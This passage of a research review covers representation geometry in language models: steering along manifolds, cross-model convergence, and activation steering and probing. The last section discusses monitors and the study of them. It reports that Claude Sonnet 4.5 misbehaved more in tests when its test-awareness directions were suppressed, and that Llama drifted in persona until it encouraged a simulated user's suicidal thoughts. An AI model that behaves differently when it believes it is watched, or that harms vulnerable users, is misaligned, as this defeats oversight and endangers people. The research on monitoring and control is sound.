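In the weekday questions, the layer matters partly because the two steering sites have different roles. At the weekday's token, the activation represents the day in the question. Steering it changed the answer correctly about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but never by layer 22. Steering at the last token never succeeded until layer 18, but reached 83% success by layer 31, when the model has largely worked out its answer. Steering therefore has a smooth effect near the end of the calculation and a stepwise effect at its input.

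Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* calls the match between the two spaces a "precise correspondence" and describes it as striking because the geometries of representation and behaviour need not align at all. They need not align at an arbitrary layer, but some alignment is expected four layers before the output, where an activation mainly serves to determine the next token. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) notes that plateaus become more pronounced as the distance between the change and the measurement grows. Plateaus have little room to develop in only four layers, so we should see a smooth output when steering at layer 28 whether or not the underlying representation is continuous.

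The choice of task also favours a close match. The answer to each question is a value of the concept, and the team looked only at the next token. The seven day names share 74% of the probability at the answer position in their weekday questions, compared with 2% at the point of measurement in the sentences Gupta and colleagues used. Gupta's team preferred those sentences because a prompt that requires a day as its answer might force the representation into separate states. But with so little probability on the days, the eight-entry behaviour space captures only a small part of what the model does, so their measurements in the late-layer activations are important.

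Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that all their experiments manipulate the output directly, that more interesting control would require changing intermediate quantities, and that the geometry of refusal or sycophancy may be less visible in the output. Their abstract calls geometry "the proper object" for control, but their evidence supports the narrower claim that, late in the network, a path through the averages of neighbouring values gives more orderly outputs than a straight line between distant ones. That may be enough to get the model to say "Tuesday", even if the gaps between the averages have no meaning.

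Gupta's team acknowledges that researchers don't yet know what causes plateaus or whether low sensitivity reliably marks natural activations, and that the high sensitivity between days might depend on how the team fitted the spline. The test also has no positive control. Steps appear even between unrelated prompts, so a deep network might turn almost any early movement into steps. Steps can't count as evidence that the model represents weekdays discretely until someone shows that the same test gives a smooth result for a concept the model represents continuously.

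Gupta's team thanks Thomas Fel, one of Wurgaft's co-authors, for comments on the draft, but the Goodfire team does not appear to have published a reply as of early October 2026.

### Why colour is a better test

Weekdays are a poor choice for settling the question in general, because there are only seven of them, each is a single token, and people rarely need a value between Monday and Tuesday. A finding that they are discrete is weak evidence about quantities such as length, brightness or position. Gupta and colleagues make this point and suggest colour as the next case.

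A model that accepts images can receive any hue between green and blue, so ordinary inputs produce intermediate activations without interpolation. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) finds that hue forms a continuous but distorted loop in such models. Hues that people would call "green" lie close together, so the arrangement partly follows colour names.

A good experiment would fit the loop to some hues, then steer an early layer to the positions where the left-out hues should be. If the representation is continuous, the model should behave as it does when it is given those hues, for instance when picking which of two patches is closer to a third, and sensitivity should show no dips centred on the colour names. Dips there would mean that the names act as separate states, as the weekdays seem to. The experiment should not require the model to name the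 colour, because the answer would switch abruptly from "green" to "blue" even if everything before it were smooth.

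## Whether different models arrive at the same geometry

Finding a shape in one network doesn't show that other networks have it. The month circle recurs in several language models, which is encouraging, but shapes that look alike in a plot can still differ greatly. For example, Gupta and colleagues found steps around the weekday ring that were much sharper in Mistral 7B than in GPT-2 XL.

We have good reason to expect some agreement between models, because those trained on ordinary text encounter similar co-occurrence statistics, and those that predict the same process have the same ideal belief states to track. But we can't infer from this how much of the geometry should recur. Two models could agree on the distances between the months, only on which months are close together, or only on the answers they give.

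### Comparing two geometries

Activations from two models can't be compared number by number. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, gives an example in which one network represents a picture of a Persian cat as a list of 512 numbers and another represents it as a list of 2,048. Nothing links the fifth number in one list to the fifth in the other.

One solution is to give both models the same inputs and compare how the inputs relate to one another within each model. The inner products of all pairs of activations form a similarity matrix K, and the distances follow from it:

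distance(i, j)² = K(i, i) + K(j, j) − 2K(i, j)

Rotating the whole activation space changes every coordinate but leaves K unchanged. The other solution is an alignment map, which converts one model's activations into the other's. Researchers fit the map on some shared inputs and test it on new ones.

Suppose three models each place four words on a line, with these distances:

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
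|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| car, bus | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| dog, car | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| cat, car | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| dog, bus | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| cat, bus | 6 | 12 | 3 |

In all three models, "cat" and "dog" are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are "car" and "bus". The distances between words also have the same order in Models 1 and 2, though the animals are much further from the vehicles in Model 2. The order is different in Model 3, and the rank correlation between its distances and Model 1's is only 0.43.

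Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank such criteria by strength. Equal distances imply the same order of distances, which implies the same neighbours, but neither implication holds in reverse. They argue that much of the recent disagreement about whether models converge arises because studies use criteria of different strength.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

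In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data they learned from. Their main evidence came from comparing vision models that processed images with language models that processed the captions. For each image and its caption, they counted how many of the image's ten nearest neighbours matched the caption's ten nearest neighbours. The overlap grew with the language model's ability.

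Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger models can look more alike by chance. First, measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare two entire similarity matrices. CKA is above zero even for unrelated representations, and it rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so their best match tends to be higher.

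To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and repeated the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. This gives a threshold that unrelated data rarely exceed. The calibrated score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. An observed score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

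Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, which is still some way above zero, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models shared neighbours without sharing the distances to them. The researchers therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are near each other. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since matching distances would imply matching neighbours.

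Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the calibration may remove a real trend. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and the threshold for the best match depends on the layers where that level is highest. In the LLaMA-1 family, this calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, either in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its sign in all four families they tested. They conclude that whether the whole geometry converges remains an open question. The LLaMA-1 result covers only three model sizes, too few to establish a trend in either direction.

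Another of their results is a problem for both hypotheses. Huh's team clipped extreme activation values before comparing models. In the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, the correlation between model size and neighbour overlap was 0.84 with clipping and −0.92 without it. A few very large activation values can apparently determine whether larger models seem to converge.

The overlap is also small. With 256 images, the typical vision and language models in Shi's tests shared 9.1% of their ten nearest neighbours. With 16,384 images, they shared 0.85%. Koepke and colleagues had taken a similar fall as evidence that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the test becoming stricter, because the ten nearest images in a larger collection are closer together and harder to tell apart. The overlap expected by chance fell even faster, from 3.9%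 to 0.06%, so the measured overlap rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times. The agreement is well above chance, but most of the nearest neighbours still differ between models.

Real vision and language models also differ by more than a stretch, which is the only difference between Models 1 and 2 in the table. Shi and colleagues looked for a single increasing function that would turn the distances in one model into those in the other, but it explained almost nothing beyond what a straight-line relation already did. The real models are more like Models 1 and 3, which share some neighbours but order the distances differently.

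None of these tests provides evidence for or against the claim about reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the reported agreement may reflect spurious correlations, and even real agreement could come from shared habits in how people photograph and describe things.

### Why translations have similar neighbours

A sentence and its translation are a simpler case than an image and its caption. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive where in a network the sentence and its translation should have similar representations. Two of the team, Korchinski and Wyart, also worked on the derivation of the month circle.

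They assume that a hidden tree generates each sentence. A symbol at the top expands into more specific symbols, which expand again until the lowest level gives the words. Two languages share the symbols and rules of the upper levels but have their own at the lower levels, so a sentence and its translation have the same upper tree. In the main experiments, sentences had 16 words and trees had four levels of rules, and the languages shared the top one, two or three levels.

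An ideal predictor works up from the words so far to probabilities for the higher symbols, then back down to the next word. With four levels, this takes seven steps. If each layer holds the result of one step, the representations of translations should differ in the early layers, which process words, be most similar in the middle, and differ again near the output. Eight-layer transformers followed this pattern, as did pairs of transformers that each learned only one of the languages. Similarity was higher when the languages shared more levels, and nearly absent when the model had too little training data to learn the shared rules.

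Doshi and colleagues distinguish this similarity of neighbours from alignment, which requires the shared information to lie along the same directions. They tested alignment by training a linear probe on one language and applying it unchanged to the other. When the training text kept the languages apart, the probe didn't transfer well, however much text there was. It began to transfer once enough sentences mixed the two languages, and the amount of text needed was inversely proportional to the rate of mixing. A model can therefore represent a concept with the same shape in both languages but along different directions, so that a single probe doesn't work for both.

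The theory also predicts that a model's representations of translations will become more similar if we subtract from each layer whatever a linear map can predict from the previous layer. This is because middle layers still carry word-level information from earlier layers, which should hide what the languages share. The subtraction did increase similarity in most layers of Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B, for English-Romanian and English-Polish translations.

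That is good evidence for the account of layers, but the account assumes that the languages share an underlying hierarchy. Doshi and colleagues suggest that images and captions might also be two surface forms of one hierarchy, but they did not test this. The theory correctly predicts that similarity weakens for languages with less training text, roughly as a power law, but its exponent is 0.5, compared with 0.2 in measurements on a real multilingual model.

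### Agreement at the output

Language models agree more closely in their predictions than in their activations. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including some that are not transformers. All of them processed the same set of texts. For each model, Picozzi measured the distance between the next-token probabilities p and q for every pair of texts:

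d(p, q) = 2 arccos( Σ √(pᵢqᵢ) )

This is the Fisher–Rao distance, which uses the same sum as the Hellinger distance and ranks pairs of distributions in the same order. Two models' distances can then be compared by rank correlation, as in the example with four words, even if the models have different vocabularies. The correlation averaged 0.88 over pairs of models. For distances between activations, it averaged 0.62 in the middle layer and 0.61 in the last.

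The gap arises because a layer's activations can be multiplied by any invertible matrix and the next layer can undo the multiplication. This can change the distances between activations without changing the outputs. Output probabilities can't vary in this way, and models that predict the same text well must also give similar probabilities. High agreement between outputs therefore partly reflects the fact that all ten models are competent. Picozzi calculated that, for pairs of models with the same tokens, the closeness of their predictions guarantees agreement of 0.61 to 0.67. The observed agreement was 0.76 to 0.83.

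To separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture, Picozzi trained three types of small network on artificial languages with known probabilities. Changing the language changed the output geometry by almost exactly the expected amount, while changing the architecture hardly affected it.

The 0.62 agreement for activations may matter more for interpretability. Training could have produced almost any distances between activations without changing the outputs, so the outputs alone don't explain this much agreement.

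### The same function with different neighbours

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how far a network's geometry can vary while its function stays exactly the same. A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves every output unchanged. In a network with a ReLU, for example, we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by 4 and divide its outgoing weight by 4. Take a layer of two neurons whose activities simply add up to the output, and apply this to the first neuron:

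| Input | Activation before | Activation after | Output, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 1) | (4, 1) | 2 |
| Q | (2, 1) | (8, 1) | 3 |
| R | (1, 3) | (4, 3) | 4 |

Before the change, P is at distance 1 from Q and 2 from R. Afterwards, it is at distance 4 from Q and still 2 from R, so its nearest neighbour changes from Q to R. Two networks that compute the same thing can therefore fail even the weakest criterion in the earlier comparison.

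Theiss and colleagues prove that, for networks with one hidden layer, the symmetries they catalogue change activations only by rescaling neurons, duplicating them, or adding neurons whose effects on the output cancel. Wider networks allow more of each. If the inputs have enough dimensions, a sufficiently wide ReLU network can keep its function while its similarity matrix correlates almost perfectly, positively or negatively, with any chosen reference matrix. For twelve inputs, such as the months, 65 neurons beyond the minimum are enough. The correlation between two models' similarity matrices therefore doesn't prove whether they compute the same function.

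These statements are about which networks exist, but training doesn't choose among them at random. Weight decay, for example, pushes training toward networks with a smaller sum of squared weights. If the first neuron in the example began with incoming and outgoing weights each of length 1, the change would raise its sum from 2 to 16.06. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all the networks with the smallest sum have the same similarity matrix, whatever their width. In that matrix, each feature is weighted in proportion to its contribution to the output.

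Experiments by Shi and colleagues support this for small networks. The team trained linear networks to compress and reconstruct data, then compared separate runs. Without weight decay, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size agreed on distances or neighbours to within the chosen tolerance. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards. In image classifiers trained on 250,000 pictures, all 96 pairs agreed on both distances and neighbours with weight decay. All 96 also agreed on neighbours without it, although the team had predicted they would not, so neighbours may be more stable in practice than the theory requires.

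The proofs by Theiss and colleagues don't cover transformers, and weight decay is only one of many influences on a large model's weights. We therefore can't yet say that weight decay explains the agreement of 0.62.

### One class of shapes for modular addition

Small networks trained on modular addition provide a test case in which a formula describes the whole geometry. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder, here after division by 59. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that a transformer with ordinary attention solves this task differently from one whose attention is fixed to be uniform. This seemed to contradict the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar mechanisms.

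According to Zhong's team, both versions place each number a on a circle at the angle θₐ = 2πfa/59, where f is a whole number called the frequency. The "Clock" network then computes the point at the angle θₐ + θ_b. The "Pizza" network adds the two points as vectors:

(cos θₐ + cos θ_b, sin θₐ + sin θ_b)

The Clock's points lie on a circle. The Pizza's points fill a disc, because points on opposite sides of the circle cancel.

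Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that both versions make the disc. Each neuron in the first layer after attention responds approximately as

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ)

where the phases φ and ψ set which a and which b excite it most. They prove that if every neuron has equal phases, the neurons with one frequency together form the disc. If the phases are independent, they form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, with coordinates (cos θₐ, sin θₐ, cos θ_b, sin θ_b). Adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth flattens the torus into the disc.

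The team tested this on hundreds of trained networks. In both versions of the transformer, most neurons had nearly equal phases, and the two versions' distributions were almost indistinguishable. In a Clock network released by Zhong's team, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance within one frequency, as expected for a disc. A simpler network that received the two numbers side by side learned the torus instead.

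This is convincing evidence that the two attention designs don't lead to different shapes. The broader conclusion, that all the architectures use one class of manifolds, depends on counting both the disc and the torus as members. Their topology differs, because a torus has two independent loops and encloses a hollow space, while a disc has neither. If the class includes the torus and any flattened version of it, the claim allows considerable variety. The broader conclusion also rests on a single task.

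The networks' frequencies also differ, which matters for laws. In the team's main comparison, the Clock network had a group of neurons with frequency 21, and the Pizza network had one with frequency 17. On the circle with frequency 17, the neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52, because 17 × 7 = 119 is one more than two full turns of 59. With frequency 21, they are 14 and 45. The circles have the same shape but put different numbers next to each other. Each network has several frequencies, so its neighbours overall are a mixture, but a measure of neighbour overlap could still give these networks a low score even though they have the same kind of geometry. Researchers recognise the match only because they know the task well enough to relabel the numbers.

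### The level at which a law could hold

Different models' geometries agree most at the output. One possible law is that the training data and the model's accuracy determine the order of distances between predictions, whatever the architecture. Picozzi's results come close to this. But anyone can check such a law without looking inside a model, so it would not explain how the model works.

Inside the model, the evidence for shared neighbours is stronger than the evidence for shared distances, at least for inputs with the same meaning. The modular addition networks can have the same topology without sharing neighbours, so a law about shapes may need to predict the loop and the order of values around it separately. The order of months is less likely to vary, because the text that models learn from reflects the calendar. A law about distances would also have to include the training procedure,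 since weight decay alone can determine whether the distances in two runs agree.

Most of these comparisons use varied sentences or pictures, and a score averaged over a thousand captions is very little evidence of how models represent the months. Comparing the twelve-by-twelve similarity matrix of the months at a comparable layer in many models would test the claims about representation manifolds more directly. It would also show whether the distances around the circle recur across models, as the prediction about equal steps requires. Until researchers have shown that they do, an engineer who has fitted the month curve in one model should expect a similar loop in the next model but measure the distances along it again.

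## What geometry offers for controlling and checking deployed models

Engineers could use representation geometry to control a model's behaviour, detect its internal states or predict its failures. To control behaviour, they need an intervention that has the intended effect in ordinary conversations and changes little else. To detect a state such as a false belief, awareness of being tested or an unusual input, they need a measurement that works on a single conversation and seldom raises a false alarm. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. To predict failures before release, engineers need to identify the inputs that will cause them before anyone has run those inputs.

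Most tests of curved geometry concern control. The detectors already in use read straight directions, and there is very little evidence on prediction.

### Steering between personas

A persona is the character that a model adopts in a conversation. Personas have no natural order, so researchers can't fit a curve through them as they can through weekdays or ages. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, find a path in another way:

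1. Give the model about 2,000 descriptions, such as "a conflict-averse pediatrician who prioritizes harmony", and ask each persona 40 questions. Average the activations in one middle layer and subtract those of the model with no persona. Each persona is now one point.
2. Connect each point to its nearest neighbours. A step costs more in directions in which nearby personas seldom vary.
3. Find the cheapest route from one persona to another and smooth it into a curve.
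4. Add points along this curve to the model's activations while it talks.

They tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 200 pairs of personas. Three psychology students then rated the naturalness of 100 dialogues from 1 to 5:

| Dialogues | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.82 | 3.41 |
| Pairs whose two paths differ most | 3.91 | 3.18 |
| Pairs whose two paths nearly coincide | 3.72 | 3.65 |

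The gain appears only where the paths differ, which is good evidence that the choice of path causes it. It is less clear how much the smoothness of the curve matters. Xu, Xu and Wu also test a path that visits real values without smoothing, a comparison missing from the weekday experiments. On Llama 3.1 8B, coherence, measured as the similarity between a persona's own responses, was 0.58 with the straight path, 0.67 with the unsmoothed path and 0.72 with the curve. Across the three models, the unsmoothed path achieved between about two thirds and all of the curve's gain in coherence over the straight path, but only about a third of its gain in how steadily personality traits moved towards their targets. Staying near real personas therefore seems to account for most of the gain in coherence, while smoothing mainly makes the transition steadier.

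The claim that persona space is curved needs another control. The team measures curvature partly by how much longer the route is than the straight line. But the points vary in roughly 20 dimensions, and with 2,000 points in that many dimensions, a route from point to point will zigzag even if the cloud is flat. Testing a flat random cloud of the same size would show how much of the extra length comes from zigzagging. The team did check that its curvature estimates don't simply reflect how densely the personas are packed.

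Distances along the curved route also predict behaviour somewhat better than straight-line distances. On Llama, they correctly identified which of two personas behaves more like a third 68.2% of the time, compared with 62.1% for straight-line distances and 50% expected by chance. These were meant to be clear cases, in which one persona's behaviour was at least three times as far from the third's as the other's was, yet distances along the route still gave the wrong answer in almost a third of them.

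The study compares only ways of steering activations. It omits the obvious alternative of using a written description of the intermediate character, though every persona in the study came from a written description.

### A second test on open-ended text

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) also need no order. They collect activations with and without a behaviour and map them into a space whose coordinates include squares and products of the original ones. They then take a straight step in that space, from one group's average towards the other's, and map the result back, so the step follows a curve in the original activation space.

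Their abstract reports that the curved method "consistently outperforms" straight steering, but the results depend on the kind of test. On multiple-choice questions about traits such as power-seeking, the curved method had the larger effect in seven of eight comparisons. On open-ended text, where a language model judged how strongly a trait appeared, it had the larger effect in three comparisons, the smaller effect in four and an equal effect in one. In Llama 3.2 1B, the curved method raised rudeness by 26 points out of 100 and the straight method raised it by 86. In Phi-3.5-mini, the curved method raised it by 100 and the straight method by 61. These scores measure only the strength of the trait, so they don't show what else changed.

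Of these traits, the most important for safety is corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. Straight steering raised Llama's choice of the corrigible answer by 21 percentage points, and curved steering raised it by 17. In Phi, straight steering raised it by 2 points and curved steering by 93. Straight steering barely changed any of Phi's multiple-choice answers, although it changed the text Phi wrote a great deal, so part of the difference may come from how well straight steering, the baseline, suited the multiple-choice test.

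The two studies suggest that curved paths can help with open-ended text, but not reliably. *PersonaManifold* has the better evidence because it uses human raters and includes pairs for which the method should make no difference.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

An engineer can also change a model's behaviour by prompting it. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 methods of steering activations with two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning (training that changes the model's weights). The study tested them on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 500 target concepts from a list of SAE features. It measured each method's effect on the target concept and any losses in fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, safety and truthfulness.

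No activation method had a larger effect than the better prompt without also having larger side effects on average. The table gives some of the results for the 2B model. The first three columns are changes on scales from 0 to 2, and the last gives how much of the overall improvement remained when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English:

| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Improvement kept |
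|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR, learned steering that varies by token | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| FLAS, a learned flow through activation space | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 43% |
| Adding the difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Fine-tuning had a larger effect, but it also reduced relevance more. The advantage of steering is that engineers can increase its strength beyond what a prompt achieves.

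None of the 23 methods follows a fitted representation manifold, so the benchmark doesn't test manifold steering directly. It does include methods that don't add one fixed direction, and their results show that replacing a straight line with a curve is evidently not enough by itself. FLAS moves activations along learned paths and has a strong effect in English, but loses more than half of its improvement in other languages. Spherical Steering rotates activations towards a target direction while keeping their length constant. Its overall improvement is less than 0.1, so the 2B comparison leaves it out.

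*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) identifies a different weakness of ordinary steering. It treats a prompt as an intervention and finds that the prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Common steering methods don't reproduce this pattern. The paper's PSR models, which include A-PSR, learn how strongly to intervene at each token. They compare favourably with prompting on personas and on AxBench, an earlier benchmark. Yang and colleagues confirm the advantage on AxBench's measures, but it disappears when they count more kinds of side effect. Manifold steering determines where an activation should move, but a method for open-ended text also has to determine when to move it.

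*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different benchmark, which varies how specific the target is. A broad target might be enthusiasm, and its narrowest version is using the word "hooray". On Gemma 2 9B, the best steering method scored 2.94 out of 4 on broad targets, close to the 2.96 and 3.02 of two prompting methods. On exact wording it scored 1.72, while both prompting methods scored 3.12. Exact wording favours prompts because a prompt can name the required word. Traits such as honesty are closer to the broad targets, where the gap is small.

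These benchmarks mostly test behaviors that a model will produce when told to. Steering would be more valuable where instructions don't work, for example if a model hides what it is doing or a user persuades it to ignore its developer. A method that loses to prompting on AxBench could still be useful in those cases, but researchers would have to show this separately.

### Activations the model never produces

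An intervention can also pass its test while having side effects that the test doesn't detect. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined three common techniques: adding differences between average activations, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and swapping directions found by distributed alignment search. All three moved activations away from the model's natural distribution.

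Their small example shows how this can mislead. A network receives four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and computes three hidden units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

If their sum is above zero, the network chooses class A, and otherwise class B. Each class has two natural inputs. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the B inputs should turn them into A:

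| Input | Activation | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, first, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Steering succeeds both times, but for the first B input it works only through u₃. Since u₃ is zero for every natural input, the network does not use this route on natural inputs. A researcher who looked only at the answers would miss this and conclude that the network normally tells A from B along this direction.

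The unnatural activity can also cause errors in contexts where the intervention wasn't tested. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, with the score u₃ + c − 1, where c depends on the context. The score for A becomes u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃, and the score for B is always 0.25. With c = 0, the network still classifies the steered input as A, because the scores for A and B tie and the example assigns ties to A. With c = 0.8, the input's score for C is 0.3, so the network chooses C, although it would still classify every natural input in that context as A or B. An engineer who tested the intervention only with c = 0 would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

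An unnatural activation can be harmless if the part that changed doesn't affect later layers, or if the claim a researcher is testing doesn't depend on it. But no one can test a deployed model in every context, so keeping interventions close to natural activations is a sensible precaution.

A fitted curve is one way to keep edited activations close to natural ones, if natural activations lie along it, which is doubtful for the stretches between weekdays. Grant and colleagues' method needs no curve. They search for directions to swap while penalising the distance between the edited activation and the average natural activation with the same values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty made the edited activations more natural without making the swaps less accurate. The researchers caution that smaller departures from natural activations reduce the risk of activating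 unused routes but don't remove it.

### What monitors read

Goodfire built probes for the Japanese internet company Rakuten that use the strengths of SAE directions to flag personal data in messages to the company's AI assistant. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a check in which researchers found directions associated with awareness of being tested and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests. Both methods use straight directions. Suppressing a direction can also produce unnatural activations, so researchers need to compare the effects with those of equally large changes in unrelated directions.

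In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) monitor something much closer to *PersonaManifold*'s subject, in larger models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They asked each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded 1,200 responses per role. They then subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour to get a single direction, the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis tracks how far it has moved from its usual helpful character. The models stayed close to that character during coding and other practical tasks, but tended to move away from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked about the model's own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

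The team also uses the axis for control. Activation capping changes the model's activations only when its position on the axis leaves the normal range, and then moves it back. They report that this reduced harmful responses without reducing the models' capabilities. Because capping intervenes only outside that range, it should disturb ordinary conversations less than steering every token would.

Persona space has several dimensions in this study too, since it took 4 to 19 principal components to explain 70% of the variation between roles. A single direction was still enough to track drift. This isn't surprising, because a monitor only has to separate dangerous positions from safe ones, and a single direction can often do that even if the points lie on a curve.

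Measuring an activation's distance from a curve could improve a monitor if dangerous activations lay somewhere other than at one end of a direction. On a month circle of radius one, for example, no month lies at the centre, but both of the centre's coordinates are 0, well within their normal range of −1 to 1. A monitor that checked each coordinate separately would miss an activation there, while one that measured distance from the circle would flag it. This distance might be useful, since weekday activations move towards the centre when the day is uncertain. Nobody has yet shown that it helps to detect unusual inputs in a deployed system.

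Even where a linear map can recover a model's belief state, that state contains only what the model has inferred, so a monitor also needs access to the truth to identify a false belief.

### When information is ready for use

A linear probe can often read information that the model no longer needs. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) looked for a geometric measure that would distinguish this information from what the model still needs. They gave Ministral 3 8B Reasoning nested logic problems with up to 31 true-or-false steps. The model worked through the steps in a fixed order and wrote down each result. On the longest problems, it gave the right final answer 99% of the time this way, compared with 59% when it had to answer immediately.

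For each step, they compared the activations from problems where the result was true with those where it was false. They used manifold capacity, the measure of separability from neuroscience, which here is

α = 2 / N*

where N* is the number of randomly chosen dimensions needed to keep the two groups separable. If 20 dimensions are enough, the capacity is 0.1, and if 10 are enough, it is 0.2.

The capacity for a step rose sharply just before the model wrote that step's result, then fell. It rose again, though less, when a later step needed the result. Probe accuracy stayed high long after the first peak. The same pattern appeared when the model judged whether applicants described in prose met a set of criteria. The main effects also appeared in Qwen2.5-14B and gpt-oss-20b.

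This is the clearest case so far of geometry adding to what a probe shows. High probe accuracy shows that the information is available, while high capacity suggests that the model has prepared it for use. The team calls this "Dynamic Manifold Management". The timing alone doesn't prove that the model needs the separation to compute the result.

The capacity measure can't be used as a monitor yet. The team computed it from 256 problems with known answers, aligned at matching points in the text, whereas a monitor would have to work from one conversation, usually without a known answer. The measure would be useful as a warning sign only if capacity is lower before mistakes. The applicant task could test this, because Ministral made mistakes in a version with a freer format, getting all the intermediate labels right for only 77% of the applicants.

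### Predicting failures

Most predictions from geometry so far are about when a method will fail, not when a model will. Grant and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and searched for directions along which to swap activations. The further the swaps pushed activations from the natural distribution, the worse the same directions worked on a new set of classes. This distance explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. Xu, Xu and Wu use the ratio of the curved distance to the straight distance to predict where steering in a straight line will produce incoherent personas, and they recommend the curved path when the ratio exceeds 1.2.

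These predictions help researchers choose their tools, but an engineer preparing a release needs to know which ordinary inputs will make the model itself fail. The closest example of predicting such a failure is still Gurnee and colleagues' attack on line-breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They could design it only after tracing the mechanism in detail, and the failure was harmless.

### Concepts with no known order

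*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* reports the best evidence for steering along curves, which comes from weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. Deception, flattery and awareness of being tested have no such agreed sequence of values to fit a curve to, and they appear over whole conversations, not in the next token.

Some methods learn the shape from the activations alone, without labels. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) does this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input. But its test of whether steering keeps the outputs natural still relies on a curve through the average outputs for known values, and there is no such curve for deception.

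*PersonaManifold* replaces the order with a large sample of points, which seems more promising for safety. Its weakness is that the points come from asking a model to play roles, such as a pediatrician. A model that deceives on request may represent deception differently from one that deceives unprompted, so a map built from role-play could leave out unprompted deception.

A convincing demonstration of control would target one such behaviour, for example telling users what they want to hear, in a model as large as those companies deploy. Researchers would fit the curve on some kinds of conversation and test it on others. They would compare it with a straight direction, an unsmoothed route through real examples, the best available prompt, and fine-tuning, with every method adjusted to reduce the behaviour by the same amount. Raters would judge the answers without knowing which method produced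 them, and a broad set of tests would measure side effects. Some users would try to restore the behaviour.

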